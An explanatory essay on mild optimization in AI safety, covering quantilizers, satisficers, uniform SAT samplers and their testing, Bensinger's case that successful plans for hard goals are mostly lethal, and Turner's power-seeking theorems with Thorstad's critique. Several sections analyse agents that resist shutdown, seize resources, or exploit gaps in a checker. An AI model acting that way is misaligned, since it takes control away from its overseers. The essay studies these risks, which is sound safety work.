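A satisficer may accept a plan to turn itself into a maximizer, because maximizing is a good way to reach a threshold. MIRI points out that maximizing isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the plan "hand this over to a maximizer" is rare in the base distribution, the quantilizer rarely returns it, however well it scores. But if the base distribution is the behaviour of people who build AI systems for a living, handing a task to a powerful optimizer may not be rare.

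*Embedded Agency* raises the related problem that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. Arbital more hopefully describes quantilizing as some progress towards a mild optimizer that stays mild. These views are compatible because the bound limits how often a quantilizer makes an unusual kind of successor, but doesn't favour quantilizers among ordinary successors.

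Quantilizers also do badly when they make many decisions in a row. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions, and at each one the base distribution gives a shortcut a probability of one in ten. The shortcut does harm only if the agent takes it all ten times, which has a probability of one in ten billion under the base distribution. If the shortcut always has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it every time, and the harm is certain. Each decision makes the shortcut at most ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution, but over ten decisions these factors multiply. If the agent instead quantilized once, over complete ten-step plans, the chance of harm would be at most one in a billion, but the agent would have to choose its whole strategy in advance.

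According to Arbital, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of good long-run outcomes that are very improbable given the status quo. Its guarantee limits expected harm to a multiple of the base distribution's average harm, so it offers little protection where ordinary behaviour is already dangerous.

### Lotteries that only look fair

The odds in a random choice depend on how the planner describes the options. Suppose a van has to cover 120 km at a speed between 30 and 60 km/h. If the planner picks the speed uniformly at random, the van has a one-in-three chance of going slower than 40 km/h. If the planner instead picks the travel time uniformly at random, between two and four hours, the chance is one in two.

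The same problem arises when plans are computer programs. Among all programs of a given length, a plan that needs little code appears many more times than one that needs a lot, because the rest of the program can be filler. Choosing a program uniformly at random therefore heavily favors simple plans, much as breadth-first search does.

A fair lottery can also give a biased result if the list of entrants is biased. Suppose a powerful search finds the 50 acceptable plans, keeps the ten that give it the most control, and lets a lottery pick one of the ten. The draw is fair, but the shortlist has already contributed log2(50/10), or 2.3 bits, of hidden optimization. If five of the 50 plans are harmful and all five make the shortlist, the chance of harm rises from 10% to 50%. The same problem arises when plans are sampled from an AI model, because the quantilizer's bound is relative to how often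 the model itself proposes dangerous plans. If training has raised that rate from one in a million to one in a hundred, the bound at q = 0.01 is 100%, so it no longer limits the risk.

A search that includes a random step can still favor some acceptable plans over others. Suppose a search starts at a random place in a fixed list of 1,000 plans and reads on, going back to the top if it reaches the end, until it finds an acceptable plan. If only plans 100 and 110 are acceptable, the search returns plan 110 when it starts between 101 and 110, which happens 1% of the time, and plan 100 the other 99% of the time. Restarting a hill-climbing search from random points has the same flaw, because it favors the plans that more starting points lead to.

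If an operator reruns a quantilizer until he sees a plan he likes, he is doing the selecting himself, and the extra draws weaken the bound. With q = 0.01, 100 runs make 10,000 draws on average, and a one-in-a-million danger can come up as often as one time in a hundred. Adding a rule before the search, such as "no overtime", doesn't weaken the bound this way, because it doesn't change the relative odds of the remaining plans.

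### Picking a random solution to a formula

Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem in which the test is exact. A Boolean formula combines variables that can each be true or false, and a solution is a choice of values that makes the formula true. A SAT solver is a program that stops at the first solution it finds, so its search order determines which solution it returns.

One solution is often enough, but engineers who test chip designs need a fair selection. They write the rules for valid inputs as a formula and simulate the chip on random solutions. *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2014) explains that nobody knows in advance where the bugs are, so every solution is as likely as any other to reveal one. The engineers therefore want every solution to come up equally often.

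Making a solver's choices random doesn't make it return every solution equally often. The formula "a or b" has three solutions. Suppose a solver tosses a coin to set a, then tosses another to set b if b can still be either. If a is true, b can be either, so the solver returns each of those two solutions a quarter of the time. If a is false, b must be true, so the solver returns that solution half the time instead of a third. The results can be far more uneven in larger formulas. If b is replaced by 20 variables that must all be true when a is false, the formula has 1,048,577 solutions, and the solver returns the one where a is false half the time.

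A solver could correct for this by counting the solutions. Since a is true in two of the three, the solver should make it true two thirds of the time. But counting the solutions of a large formula is much harder than finding one.

Chakraborty and colleagues' program, UniGen, needs only a rough count:

1. If the formula has only a few dozen solutions, list them all and pick one at random.
2. Otherwise, estimate the number of solutions.
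3. Add random constraints to the formula. Each one takes a random half of the variables and requires the number of true ones among them to be odd, or to be even. On average, each constraint halves the number of solutions. If there were a million to begin with, 15 constraints leave about 30.
4. Ask a SAT solver to list every remaining solution. If there are too many or too few, try again with a different number of constraints, and after a few failures give up.
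5. Pick one of the listed solutions at random.

The solver still has its own search order, but that order no longer matters because the solver lists all the solutions in the group before UniGen picks one.

A constraint that involves thousands of variables is very hard for a solver to handle. In many formulas, though, a few variables determine all the others, and UniGen needs only those in its constraints. One test formula had 486,193 variables, of which 31 determined the rest, so an average constraint involved 16 variables instead of about 243,000. Even so, each solution took 13 minutes on average.

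UniGen's proven guarantee is fairly loose. With the setting used in the experiments, it returns each solution between about one-seventh and seven times as often as a perfectly uniform choice would. If 10% of the solutions were harmful, UniGen could return a harmful one up to about 70% of the time without violating the guarantee. In practice, its sampling was much closer to uniform. On a formula with 16,384 solutions, Chakraborty and colleagues drew four million samples from UniGen and four million from a truly uniform sampler, and could hardly tell the two results apart.

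### Checking that a sampler is fair

Other samplers have also turned out to be less uniform than they looked. Simulated annealing moves from one candidate to a neighbouring one, sometimes accepting a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. *Uniform Solution Sampling Using a Constraint Solver As an Oracle* (2012) tested it and a faster relative on formulas whose solutions form two groups separated by a barrier of bad candidates, and neither sampled evenly. The paper proposed a replacement, SearchTreeSampler, which later failed a harder test.

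The simplest way to test a sampler is to run it many times and count how often each solution comes up. This isn't practical for large formulas, because any test that uses only samples needs a number of them that grows with the square root of the number of solutions. For a formula with 2^90 solutions, that is about 35 trillion samples.

*On Testing of Uniform Samplers* (Chakraborty and Meel, 2019) gets around this with a program called Barbarik. It takes one solution from the sampler under test and one from a sampler known to be uniform. It then builds a new formula, similar in structure to the original, in which half the solutions are versions of the first and half are versions of the second. If the sampler under test is uniform, it should return versions of each about half the time. If it is biased, its own solution tends to be one it favours and the other is often one it neglects, so it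 tends to return versions of its own solution more often.

On 101 formulas with up to 2^90 solutions, Barbarik accepted UniGen2, a later version of UniGen, every time, using about 1.7 million samples for each formula. It rejected SearchTreeSampler and QuickSampler, a fast program built for software testing, on all 101, and 250 samples were enough. An earlier comparison based on ordinary statistical tests had failed to separate the three. *On Testing of Samplers* (2020) describes a successor, Barbarik2, which also handles samplers meant to favour some solutions by known amounts. That is closer to what a quantilizer would need, because its base distribution is rarely uniform.

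Barbarik assumes that a sampler treats two solutions in the new formula as it would in the original. This kind of assumption fails for the proposer with two habitual orders, which is unfair even though it looks fair in pairwise tests. Barbarik randomizes the new formulas so that a sampler can't easily recognize and game them, but the proof that it catches unfair samplers still depends on the assumption.

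The other weak point is the sampler that Barbarik uses as its standard of uniformity. Chakraborty and Meel used SPUR, whose algorithm is provably uniform, but SPUR failed four of the five statistical tests that Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues (2025) ran on seven samplers in *Testing Uniform Random Samplers*. The tests measure, for example, how often each variable is true, how many variables are true at once, and how often the same solution comes up twice. On the formulas in the table, a uniform sampler should produce about 10 repeated pairs on average.

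| Sampler | Approach | Tests passed, out of 5 | Average number of repeated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGen3 | Random constraints, as in UniGen | 5 | 10 |
| KUS | Rewrites the formula so that counting is easy | 2 | 9 |
| Smarch | Counts solutions, then sets each variable at random | 1 | 11 |
| SPUR | Samples while counting the solutions | 1 | 34 |
| SearchTreeSampler | Extends many partial solutions at once | 1 | 16 |
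| QuickSampler | Rules of thumb chosen for speed | 0 | 488 |
| CMSGen | SAT solver tuned until Barbarik accepted it | 0 | 77,232 |

CMSGen is a good example of Goodhart's law. Its developers adjusted a SAT solver until it passed the Barbarik test, and it then failed the other five tests. SPUR failed even though its algorithm has a proof, and Zeyen and colleagues note that the code for a proven algorithm may still contain mistakes. KUS passed every test on small artificial formulas but failed three on realistic ones.

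UniGen3's successful results don't cover the formulas that are hardest for it, because Zeyen and colleagues kept only those on which it could produce 1,000 samples within ten minutes and a fixed amount of memory. Passing five tests also doesn't prove that a sampler is uniform.

A computer can easily shuffle a list of 1,000 plans. Randomizing the order is difficult when the acceptable set is too large to write out, which is the normal case for AI systems that search for plans or programs. UniGen's method also needs a test that can be written as a formula, so that the solver can add constraints to it. Some formal specifications allow this, but a score from a learned model usually doesn't.

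### Putting gentle plans first

A designer could choose a good search order instead of randomizing it. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong asked what it would take to build the satisficer people imagine, one that reaches its goal with little effort and leaves the rest of the world alone. One of his criteria was that it should do little to help a maximizer with the same goal or to resist a minimizer.

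A commenter replied that, to get this behaviour, the designer should order the proposals from least to most effort and harmful side effects. An agent asked to keep a room at the right brightness would then consider adjusting the curtains very early in its search. Launching a satellite to block the sun would come much later, and destroying the sun would come so late that the search would almost certainly never reach it.

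An agent that strictly follows this sequence returns the acceptable plan with the least measured effort and side effects, by the argument about descending orders of v. The commenter saw this too, and described the agent as minimizing one quantity while keeping another above a threshold. To limit the computation the search needs, he suggested that the sequence need only rise in general, not at every step.

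The measure may be wrong. Another reader pointed out that Armstrong's picture of a satisficer assumes that messing with the world takes effort. If "make ten paperclips" and "make ten paperclips and kill all humans" take nearly the same effort, the agent may choose whichever its search finds first. Arbital makes a similar point about people, who at some stage get lazy and build a machine to do the work for them, so building a powerful AI can be the low-effort plan.

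A designer can also combine the two ideas. She can rank the 50 acceptable plans by measured side effects, drop the worse half, and pick at random from the other 25. The table gives the chance of harm if five of the 50 plans are harmful:

| Method | If the measure ranks the harmful plans last | If it ranks them first |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all 50 | 10% | 10% |
| Take the gentlest plan | 0% | 100% |
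| Shuffle the gentler half | 0% | 20% |

If these are the only two possibilities, taking the gentlest plan beats shuffling all 50 only when the designer is more than 90% sure of her measure. Shuffling only the gentler half beats a full shuffle when she is more than 50% sure, and at worst it doubles the risk. It is therefore the best of the three when she is between 50% and 90% sure. This method is a quantilizer with q = 0.5, applied to side effects instead of the score.

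### Is a quantilizer a maximizer with a short output?

One critic has argued that a quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect maximizer that has to write down its strategy in about log2(1/q) bits, and so is nothing new. Researchers had already considered making AI safe by restricting its output and weren't satisfied with the idea, so the critic counts quantilizers as a failure too.

Suppose the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, so that a strategy n bits long has a probability of roughly 2^(−n). If a quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of this distribution, and q is a little smaller than 2^(−n), it must return something at least as good as the best n-bit strategy, because that strategy alone would fill the top fraction.

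For the other half, a pseudo-random number generator can draw a long sequence of strategies from the base distribution, and anyone can run it again to get the same sequence. A strategy from the top 2^(−n) will almost certainly turn up within the first few multiples of 2^n draws, so its position in the sequence is a number of about n bits. A maximizer with slightly more than n bits can therefore write "use strategy number m from this sequence" and do as well as the quantilizer.

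By Yudkowsky's measure, a threshold that a fraction q of plans meets contributes log2(1/q) bits of optimization. At q = 0.01 that is 6.6 bits, less than it takes to write two letters of the alphabet, and a maximizer limited to 6.6 bits can choose among only about 100 strategies. With 100 bits, it could write a phrase of about 20 letters, which is long enough for "build a maximizer". A quantilizer that applied 100 bits of optimization would have a q of about 10^(−30), far too small for its bound on expected harm to offer any protection.

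But equal scores don't mean equal risks. The equivalence holds only up to a constant number of bits, which encode instructions such as how to generate the sequence. A 20-bit constant changes q by a factor of about a million. That hardly matters to a theory of how well agents perform, but it can turn a one-in-a-million danger into a certainty.

The first half of the argument also depends on a base distribution that favours short descriptions. "Build a maximizer" is short, so such a distribution would offer it fairly often, and the quantilizer's bound would give little protection against it. If the base distribution is what a careful person would do, a short description doesn't make a plan likely, and the first half fails. The second half still works, but its maximizer chooses from a random sample of what a careful person would do. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous,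 the chance that any of its 100 options is dangerous is at most one in ten thousand, which is the quantilizer's own bound.

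## The case that hard goals are dangerous in any order

The chance that a shuffled search picks a harmful plan equals the share of acceptable plans that are harmful. In the running example, five of the 50 acceptable plans were harmful, so a shuffled search did harm 10% of the time. Rob Bensinger argues in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that for a very hard goal, nearly every plan that succeeds would kill everyone. If he is right, a clever or fair search order won't help much, because there are almost no safe plans to find.

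### A random plan that works

By a plan, Bensinger means any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a state that is hard to reach. His example of a hard goal is to invent fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed simulation of a brain on a computer at high speed. Imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with short plans more likely to come up than long ones. The only thing known about the plan is that it would achieve the goal. Bensinger thinks that pressing a button to carry it out would very probably kill all humans, for three reasons:

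1. The goal is so hard that a successful plan usually has to gain a lot of knowledge and technological ability on the way, enough to do many other dangerous things.
2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. These steps help with almost any goal, so researchers call them convergent instrumental strategies.
3. People's bodies, and the food, water, air and sunlight they live on, are resources. People are also a threat, because they could build a rival AI with a different plan.

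Bensinger thinks the danger comes from the task itself, so a plan can be dangerous even if the system producing it doesn't hate people, isn't conscious and isn't an agent. He accepts that some successful plans would be harmless, but thinks the vast majority would not.

Armstrong's paperclip agent had a harmless plan within easy reach, because it could press a button. Nobody knows of a button for whole-brain emulation.

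### What share of the plans is lethal

Bensinger's three reasons explain why a successful plan would involve dangerous abilities and why using them against people might help the plan. They don't show what share of successful plans would use them that way. The conclusion depends on that share, and he supports "very high probability" with only these reasons, not a calculation.

The size of the share matters a great deal to anyone choosing a search order. The table shows how many times as likely a proposer must be to offer each harmless plan as each lethal one, if the search is to return a lethal plan only 1% of the time:

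| Share of acceptable plans that are lethal | Chance of a lethal plan after a fair shuffle | Preference for harmless plans needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11 times |
| 50% | 50% | 99 times |
| 99% | 99% | about 9,800 times |
| 99.9999% | 99.9999% | about 99 million times |

"Dangerous in any order" is a slight exaggeration, because a search that began with a harmless successful plan would return it, however many lethal plans came later. But when nearly all the successful plans are lethal, the proposer has to be extremely good at telling harmless plans from lethal ones, and a mild aversion to harm makes almost no difference.

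One reader asked why lethal plans should dominate a sample of successful plans. Bensinger's second reason suggests an answer: if plans that seize resources work more often, they will be more common among the successes. Their share of the successes also depends on how common they were among all plans. Suppose one plan in a thousand seizes the world's resources, and such plans are a thousand times as likely to work as the others. Then about half of the successful plans seize the world's resources. To make up 99.9% of the successes, these plans would have to be about a million times as likely to work.

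The preference for short plans complicates this further. If each extra bit of description halves a plan's chance of coming up, adding a 20-bit instruction to seize resources makes the plan about a million times rarer. But instructions to avoid harming anyone also add bits, possibly many for a task like this. Nobody has worked out which effect is larger, and it probably depends on the language the plans are written in.

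### Do trained systems draw plans at random?

Even if most successful plans are lethal, an AI system need not draw from them evenly. But Bensinger claims that current machine learning is on track to produce systems that are, in the ways that matter, more like randomly sampled plans than like a civilization of human geniuses. People's plans look reasonable to other people because people have similar values and ways of thinking, which come from a lot of complicated machinery in the brain. An AI system would need that machinery or a substitute. He describes the substitute, in effect a better proposer, as something that samples from a much narrower and safer space of plans that still contains at least one powerful enough to save the world.

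Critics replied that training is not like a random draw. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, changes the network's parameters in small steps. According to one commenter, each step reduces error as much as possible for its size, which favours simple solutions. A defender answered that this is still random sampling, with different odds, and that Bensinger's draw already favours short plans. The critics had two good replies. The first was that any training process can be described as random sampling with some odds, so anyone making the argument has to say what the odds are and how they differ from those of human learning. The second was that a preference for short plans is different from a preference for simple models of the world, which a system then uses to make plans.

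In the formula p(x)/p(A), this is a dispute about p. A bias towards simplicity doesn't settle it, because simple plans can be safe or lethal. The critics also have to assume that trained systems think somewhat as people do, and they have some grounds for this. Language models learn from human writing, and one commenter argued that they end up with internal representations much like those in the brain's language areas. Another critic noted that evolution was also a search, yet the humans it produced don't make plans that look random.

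Bensinger anticipated part of this, noting that a system can predict people without resembling them, just as a weather model doesn't have to resemble a cloud. One reader replied that resemblance may not be necessary, because an operator could ask the system how a person would do the task and follow that plan. The plans people would use are very different from the full set of plans that work. This seems right for tasks that people know how to do. For something nobody has done, the system has less to imitate, and Bensinger isn't sure that systems like GPT can become capable of such tasks.

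### A satisficer that prefers to stay on

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, approached the question mathematically, without making a claim about lethal plans. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), he and several colleagues showed that in many environments where an agent can be shut down or destroyed, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. He then found that satisficers behave similarly, so the agent doesn't have to be optimal.

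His satisficer picks evenly at random among the outcomes that meet its threshold, as a fair shuffle would. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One follows if the agent shuts down, and the other two are available only if it stays on. Their utilities are 10, 5 and 0, but we don't know which outcome has which. There are six ways to assign them, and shutdown gets each utility in two of the six. The table shows the chance that the agent stays on:

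| Outcomes that meet the threshold | Shutdown is worth 10 | Shutdown is worth 5 | Shutdown is worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| All three | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

On average, the agent stays on two thirds of the time at every threshold that some outcome meets. Averaged over all the assignments, it chooses each of the three outcomes equally often, and two of them require staying on. If shutdown led to one outcome and staying on led to 999, the agent would stay on 99.9% of the time on average.

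Search order can change this result, but only when the goal is easy. Suppose the agent always considers shutdown first and accepts it if it meets the threshold. With three outcomes, the agent stays on two thirds of the time if one outcome meets the threshold, one third of the time if two do, and never if all three do. With 1,000 outcomes, it shuts down half the time if 500 meet the threshold, but only one time in 1,000 if a single outcome does. Order matters less as the threshold rises because fewer outcomes meet it, and if only one does, the agent chooses it in any order.

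### Retargetability

Turner calls the property behind these results retargetability. If a procedure leads an agent to shut down, a slight change to its settings, such as swapping two utilities, can often make the agent stay on instead. When more of these changes lead to staying on than to shutting down, most settings lead to staying on.

Turner and Tadepalli prove the general version in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let θ be the settings of a decision procedure, such as a utility function. Write f(A | θ) for the chance that the agent ends up in A, and f(B | θ) for the chance that it ends up in B. The orbit of θ contains every version of it that comes from rearranging its entries, like the six assignments above. The procedure is retargetable from A to B in n ways if, for each θ, there are n rearrangements that meet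 three conditions. For every setting in the orbit that makes A more likely than B:

1. Each of the n rearrangements turns it into a setting that makes B more likely than A.
2. Each new setting is one that the model allows.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same new setting, even if they start from different settings.

By the theorem, every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. The proof is that each setting that favours A leads to n settings that favour B, and no two of these coincide.

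In the three-outcome case with a threshold of 10, one rearrangement swaps shutdown's utility with that of one of the other outcomes, and the second swaps it with that of the remaining outcome. Applying each to the two assignments that favour shutdown gives four different assignments that favour staying on, so n is 2. The theorem ignores ties. If the threshold is 5, the agent is equally likely to shut down or stay on in four of the six assignments, and it favours staying on in the other two.

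Turner's result covers any procedure that chooses only by expected utility, provided that B contains n rearranged copies of A. Such procedures include maximizers, minimizers, satisficers, agents that aim for an exact target, and quantilizers that draw from a uniform distribution, so the result applies to most of the milder designs discussed earlier.

The theorem doesn't cover procedures that treat outcomes differently because of what they are, such as a system that imitates people or, at least when the threshold is low, the agent that checks shutdown first. It may not cover a quantilizer based on human behaviour either. But if careful people would achieve a goal only once in a billion tries, even a one-in-a-million chance that they would choose a dangerous plan is too high for the quantilizer's guarantee to limit the risk.

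The theorem also depends on whether the agent chooses among actions or final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is very different from driving to a random destination. In Pac-Man, an agent that takes random actions will soon die, but one that picks a random final outcome and then reaches it must usually survive the first level. A search that only strings random actions together would rarely find a plan that needs power, but it would also rarely achieve a hard goal.

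For this reason, Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. They discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which a player collects treasure across many rooms. DQN, an older algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the value of the treasures cannot send it elsewhere. Go-Explore explores much better and can find items throughout the level, so changing their values can change where it goes. The argument about training is semi-formal, and Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that extending it to real-world AI systems is speculation.

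### Does counting tell us what an AI system would want?

In his thesis, Turner (2022) concluded from these theorems that an agent "would very probably resist correction," since most goals it could have would conflict with ours. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the step from "most goals" to "very probably."

Designers don't choose an agent's goal by shuffling utilities among outcomes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these at 1 and −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her, and if blackmail and murder were added to his options, most rearrangements of the values would make him a criminal. Yet nobody thinks that he was lucky to end up helpful, or that he becomes more dangerous as the list of possible crimes grows. We can't infer much about how an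 agent will behave from how it would behave with other values, unless its training could easily have given it those values.

This objection applies to the satisficer as much as to the maximizer. The two-thirds result is an average over all assignments, and if training makes shutdown's utility high in nine cases out of ten, that average is the wrong number to use. The theorem is still useful to someone who has no idea what goal the training will produce. How close designers are to that position depends on training methods, which the theorem doesn't cover.

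Thorstad also shows that the counting depends on how one describes the outcomes. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In the three-outcome case, suppose four kinds of sleep replace shutdown. Four of the six outcomes are then sleep, and the satisficer goes to sleep two thirds of the time. Either this works and designers have an easy fix, or it fails because a clever agent would see that all the dreams are much the same, in which case counting outcomes was a poor guide to begin with.

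A defender could reasonably reply that the outcomes of staying on differ in ways a goal might plausibly depend on, such as how many paperclips exist, while dreams don't. But this reply relies on a view about which goals are plausible, and the theorem was meant to work without one.

Even if agents do tend to stay on, that alone doesn't show they would cause human extinction. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would seek power even if that meant permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad adds, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering people may not even preserve an agent's options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

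Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier paper on the same theorems, describes what he calls the wise fool problem. The theorems are about agents clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning, which leave out most of human reasoning. He also thinks they don't account for moral understanding, which existing language models seem to have. In the 2026 paper, he told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

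That is evidence that the model understands the instruction better than a crude optimizer would. It's weaker evidence about what a system would do during a long task with real tools, where nobody asks it the moral question directly. Thorstad's points about motives don't fully answer Bensinger, because his random plan doesn't come from an agent. To answer him, one has to argue that plans will come from systems whose training has made them much better than random.

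Turner now shares some of these doubts. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post explaining the theorems about optimal agents. The note calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment." His main complaint is that the post gives an unrealistic picture of reward. Reward changes a network during training, but the trained network doesn't necessarily pursue reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours proving power-seeking theorems.

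He is less harsh about the work with Tadepalli, which doesn't assume optimal agents and treats reward more realistically. He has said it is informative about the default incentives of systems that choose by outcomes, such as how many diamonds a decision produces. So his reservations are mainly about applying the theorems to today's trained networks. A system that scores plans by their outcomes and accepts one above a threshold is closer to what the theorem describes, though that leaves open which outcomes its score favours.

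### What a safety specification removes

A formal safety specification, as in the guaranteed-safe approach, shrinks the acceptable set. If the specification removes a fraction s of the harmful plans and none of the harmless ones, the odds of drawing a harmful plan fall by a factor of 1 − s. The effect on the chance of harm depends on where the odds started:

| Harmful plans that the specification removes | Chance of harm, easy goal | Chance of harm, hard goal |
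|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.011% | 9% |
| 99.99% | 0.0011% | 1% |

These figures assume that plans are searched in random order. A specification that catches 99% of harmful plans makes the easy goal very safe but leaves about a 50% chance of harm with the hard one. If Bensinger is right about the share of lethal plans, a specification for a very hard goal has to be almost complete.

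Whether that's possible depends on what the specification restricts. A list of forbidden methods, such as "release no toxins", still allows every method that nobody thought of. A limit on results, such as a cap on the chance that anyone dies, can also rule out methods that nobody thought of, as long as the world model predicts their effects. One such limit could remove nearly all of the plans that worry Bensinger. It would still allow plans that keep everyone alive but take control of the food supply or make people permanently dependent on the system. His second reason implies that such plans may be common among the successful ones, because control is still useful when killing is forbidden.

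A specification also weakens Turner's result. The verifier rejects outcomes for what they are, so swapping their utilities can't bring them back. But the specification has to reject enough of the outcomes that follow from staying on. If staying on leads to 100 outcomes and shutting down to one, and the specification rejects 90 of the 100, the satisficer still stays on 10 times out of 11 on average. A rule that the agent must shut down when asked would deal with the problem directly, provided the world model can represent the ways an agent might prevent the request.

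The world model is the harder part for ambitious goals. Engineers can compare a model of an electricity grid with the real grid, and they already know most of the equipment that next year's grid will use. A plan to invent whole-brain emulation depends on technology that doesn't exist yet, so a proof about the plan's effects is only as good as the guesses about that technology built into the model. Bensinger makes the related point about training that novel science takes a system far outside the situations in which anyone has tested it.

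A specification may also be so strict that the search can't find an acceptable plan. Stopping there is safe, but the operators still want the result and may loosen the specification. Each time they do, some of the excluded plans become acceptable again.

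## Where to set the threshold and whether it should move

Operators who loosen a specification after a fruitless search are lowering the threshold, and the views above lead to different advice about doing so. People who trust early stopping want a modest threshold. The search-cost calculation sets it at the reservation value, which rises as search costs fall. If Bensinger is right, any threshold that a very hard goal requires is already dangerous. Simon compared a satisficer to a planner who checks whether a programme reaches some minimum payoff, but not whether a better one exists. He thought this was adequate for practical purposes, as long as the planner could find a reasonable minimum.

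### Errors in the test

A higher threshold lengthens the search and leaves fewer acceptable plans that the search order could lead to, which limits hidden optimization. But real tests have errors, and a higher threshold can increase the share of passing plans that passed by mistake.

A false accept is a plan that passes the test although it lacks the property the test is meant to establish. Suppose each candidate is an independent draw, and call a candidate good if it really has the property. Three numbers then describe the search:

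- p is the chance that a candidate is good.
- β is the chance that the test accepts a bad candidate.
- α is the chance that the test rejects a good one.

A single draw produces a good plan that passes with probability p(1 − α), and a bad plan that passes with probability (1 − p)β. The search returns the first plan that passes, so the chance that it returns a bad one is

(1 − p)β / ((1 − p)β + p(1 − α)).

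The table shows the result for a test that accepts 1% of bad plans and never rejects a good one:

| Share of candidates that are good | Average number of draws | Chance that the accepted plan is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 99% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. Doctors have the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, because most people who test positive are healthy. The search also takes no more than 100 draws on average, however rare good plans are, because a bad plan passes about once in 100 tries. An operator who expects the search to run forever when there are no good plans to find won't notice that there were none.

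The odds that the accepted plan is bad are (1 − p)/p times β/(1 − α). A test that passes a tenth as many bad plans therefore cuts these odds tenfold. Rejecting good plans has a much smaller effect. If the test rejects half of them, the 50% in the second row rises only to 66%.

A proof checker may have a β close to zero for the property it proves. But if the property that matters is that nobody gets hurt, and the world model leaves out a way people could get hurt, then β has to include that mistake too.

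The threshold can rise in two ways, with opposite effects on the chance that the accepted plan is bad. If the operator demands more from the plan, such as at most one blackout in a thousand years instead of one in ten years, fewer candidates are good and p falls. If she keeps the requirement and makes the test harder to pass, β falls. Suppose a good schedule gets through a simulated day 99% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time, and 1% of candidates are good. If a schedule is allowed to fail on one of 20 simulated days, the search takes 13 draws on average, and the accepted schedule is bad 87% of the time. If it has to get through all 20, the search takes 51 draws on average, and the accepted schedule is bad 58% of the time.

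### A long run of rejections

If the operator knows what share of plans are good, she learns nothing about a plan that passes from how many she rejected before it. Usually she doesn't know the share, so each rejection is evidence that good plans are rare.

Suppose she thinks the goal is equally likely to be easy, with 10% of plans good, or hard, with 0.1% good. The test again accepts 1% of bad plans and never rejects a good one. It therefore rejects 89.1% of plans if the goal is easy and 98.9% if it is hard, so a long run of rejections is evidence that the goal is hard.

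| Rejections before the first pass | Chance that the accepted plan is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 20 | 45% |
| 30 | 66% |
| 50 | 87% |
| 100 | 91% |

After 50 rejections, the operator is probably relieved when a plan passes, but she has much less reason to trust it than if it had been the first one she checked.

She should therefore decide in advance when to give up. If she will accept at most a 50% chance of a bad plan, she should stop after 23 rejections. Under this rule, she will abandon the easy goal 7% of the time and the hard one 78% of the time. She also has to count every attempt, because resetting the count when she restarts the same search would let her exceed the limit.

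An operator who gives up on a search can still pursue the goal by looking for a proposer that offers more good plans or by carrying on with a stricter test. If a plan passes after 100 rejections and then passes a second test with the same error rate, the chance that it is bad falls from 91% to about 9%. This calculation assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes, so running the same program twice on the same plan doesn't count as a second test.

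A separate test is more useful when the proposer revises its plans based on the checker's feedback. Later attempts may exploit gaps in the checker, so β can rise during the search. The operator can guard against this by withholding one test from the proposer until the end.

Even if the test made no mistakes, a long run of rejections would suggest that the goal is hard. If Bensinger is right about hard goals, a plan that passes after such a run is more likely to be dangerous in a way the test doesn't cover.

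### Where the number comes from

A designer can base the threshold on what the task requires, on a quantile of a trusted base distribution, or on the level that known safe plans reached. Suppose a delivery company has records of the last 200 schedules its planners wrote and wants software to search for new ones. The software proposes schedules much as the planners do, and its checker wrongly passes 1% of the schedules that fall short.

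| Source of the threshold | Deliveries on time | Past schedules that reached it | Chance that the accepted schedule falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's contract | 98% | 0 of 200 | At least 40%, probably |
| Best schedules with a clean safety record | 96% | 4 of 200 | 33% |
| Top tenth of past schedules | 94% | 20 of 200 | 8% |

The first row needs an assumption about p, because no schedule has reached 98%. If p, the planners' chance of writing such a schedule on each attempt, were above 1.5%, 200 attempts would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one. So p is probably below 1.5%, in which case the formula gives at least 40%.

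A fixed requirement has the advantage of staying the same when the company buys faster computers or a better proposer. Dalrymple's 98% cap on the probability of success works this way. But nobody knows in advance whether any plan can meet it, or how much selection it takes to find one.

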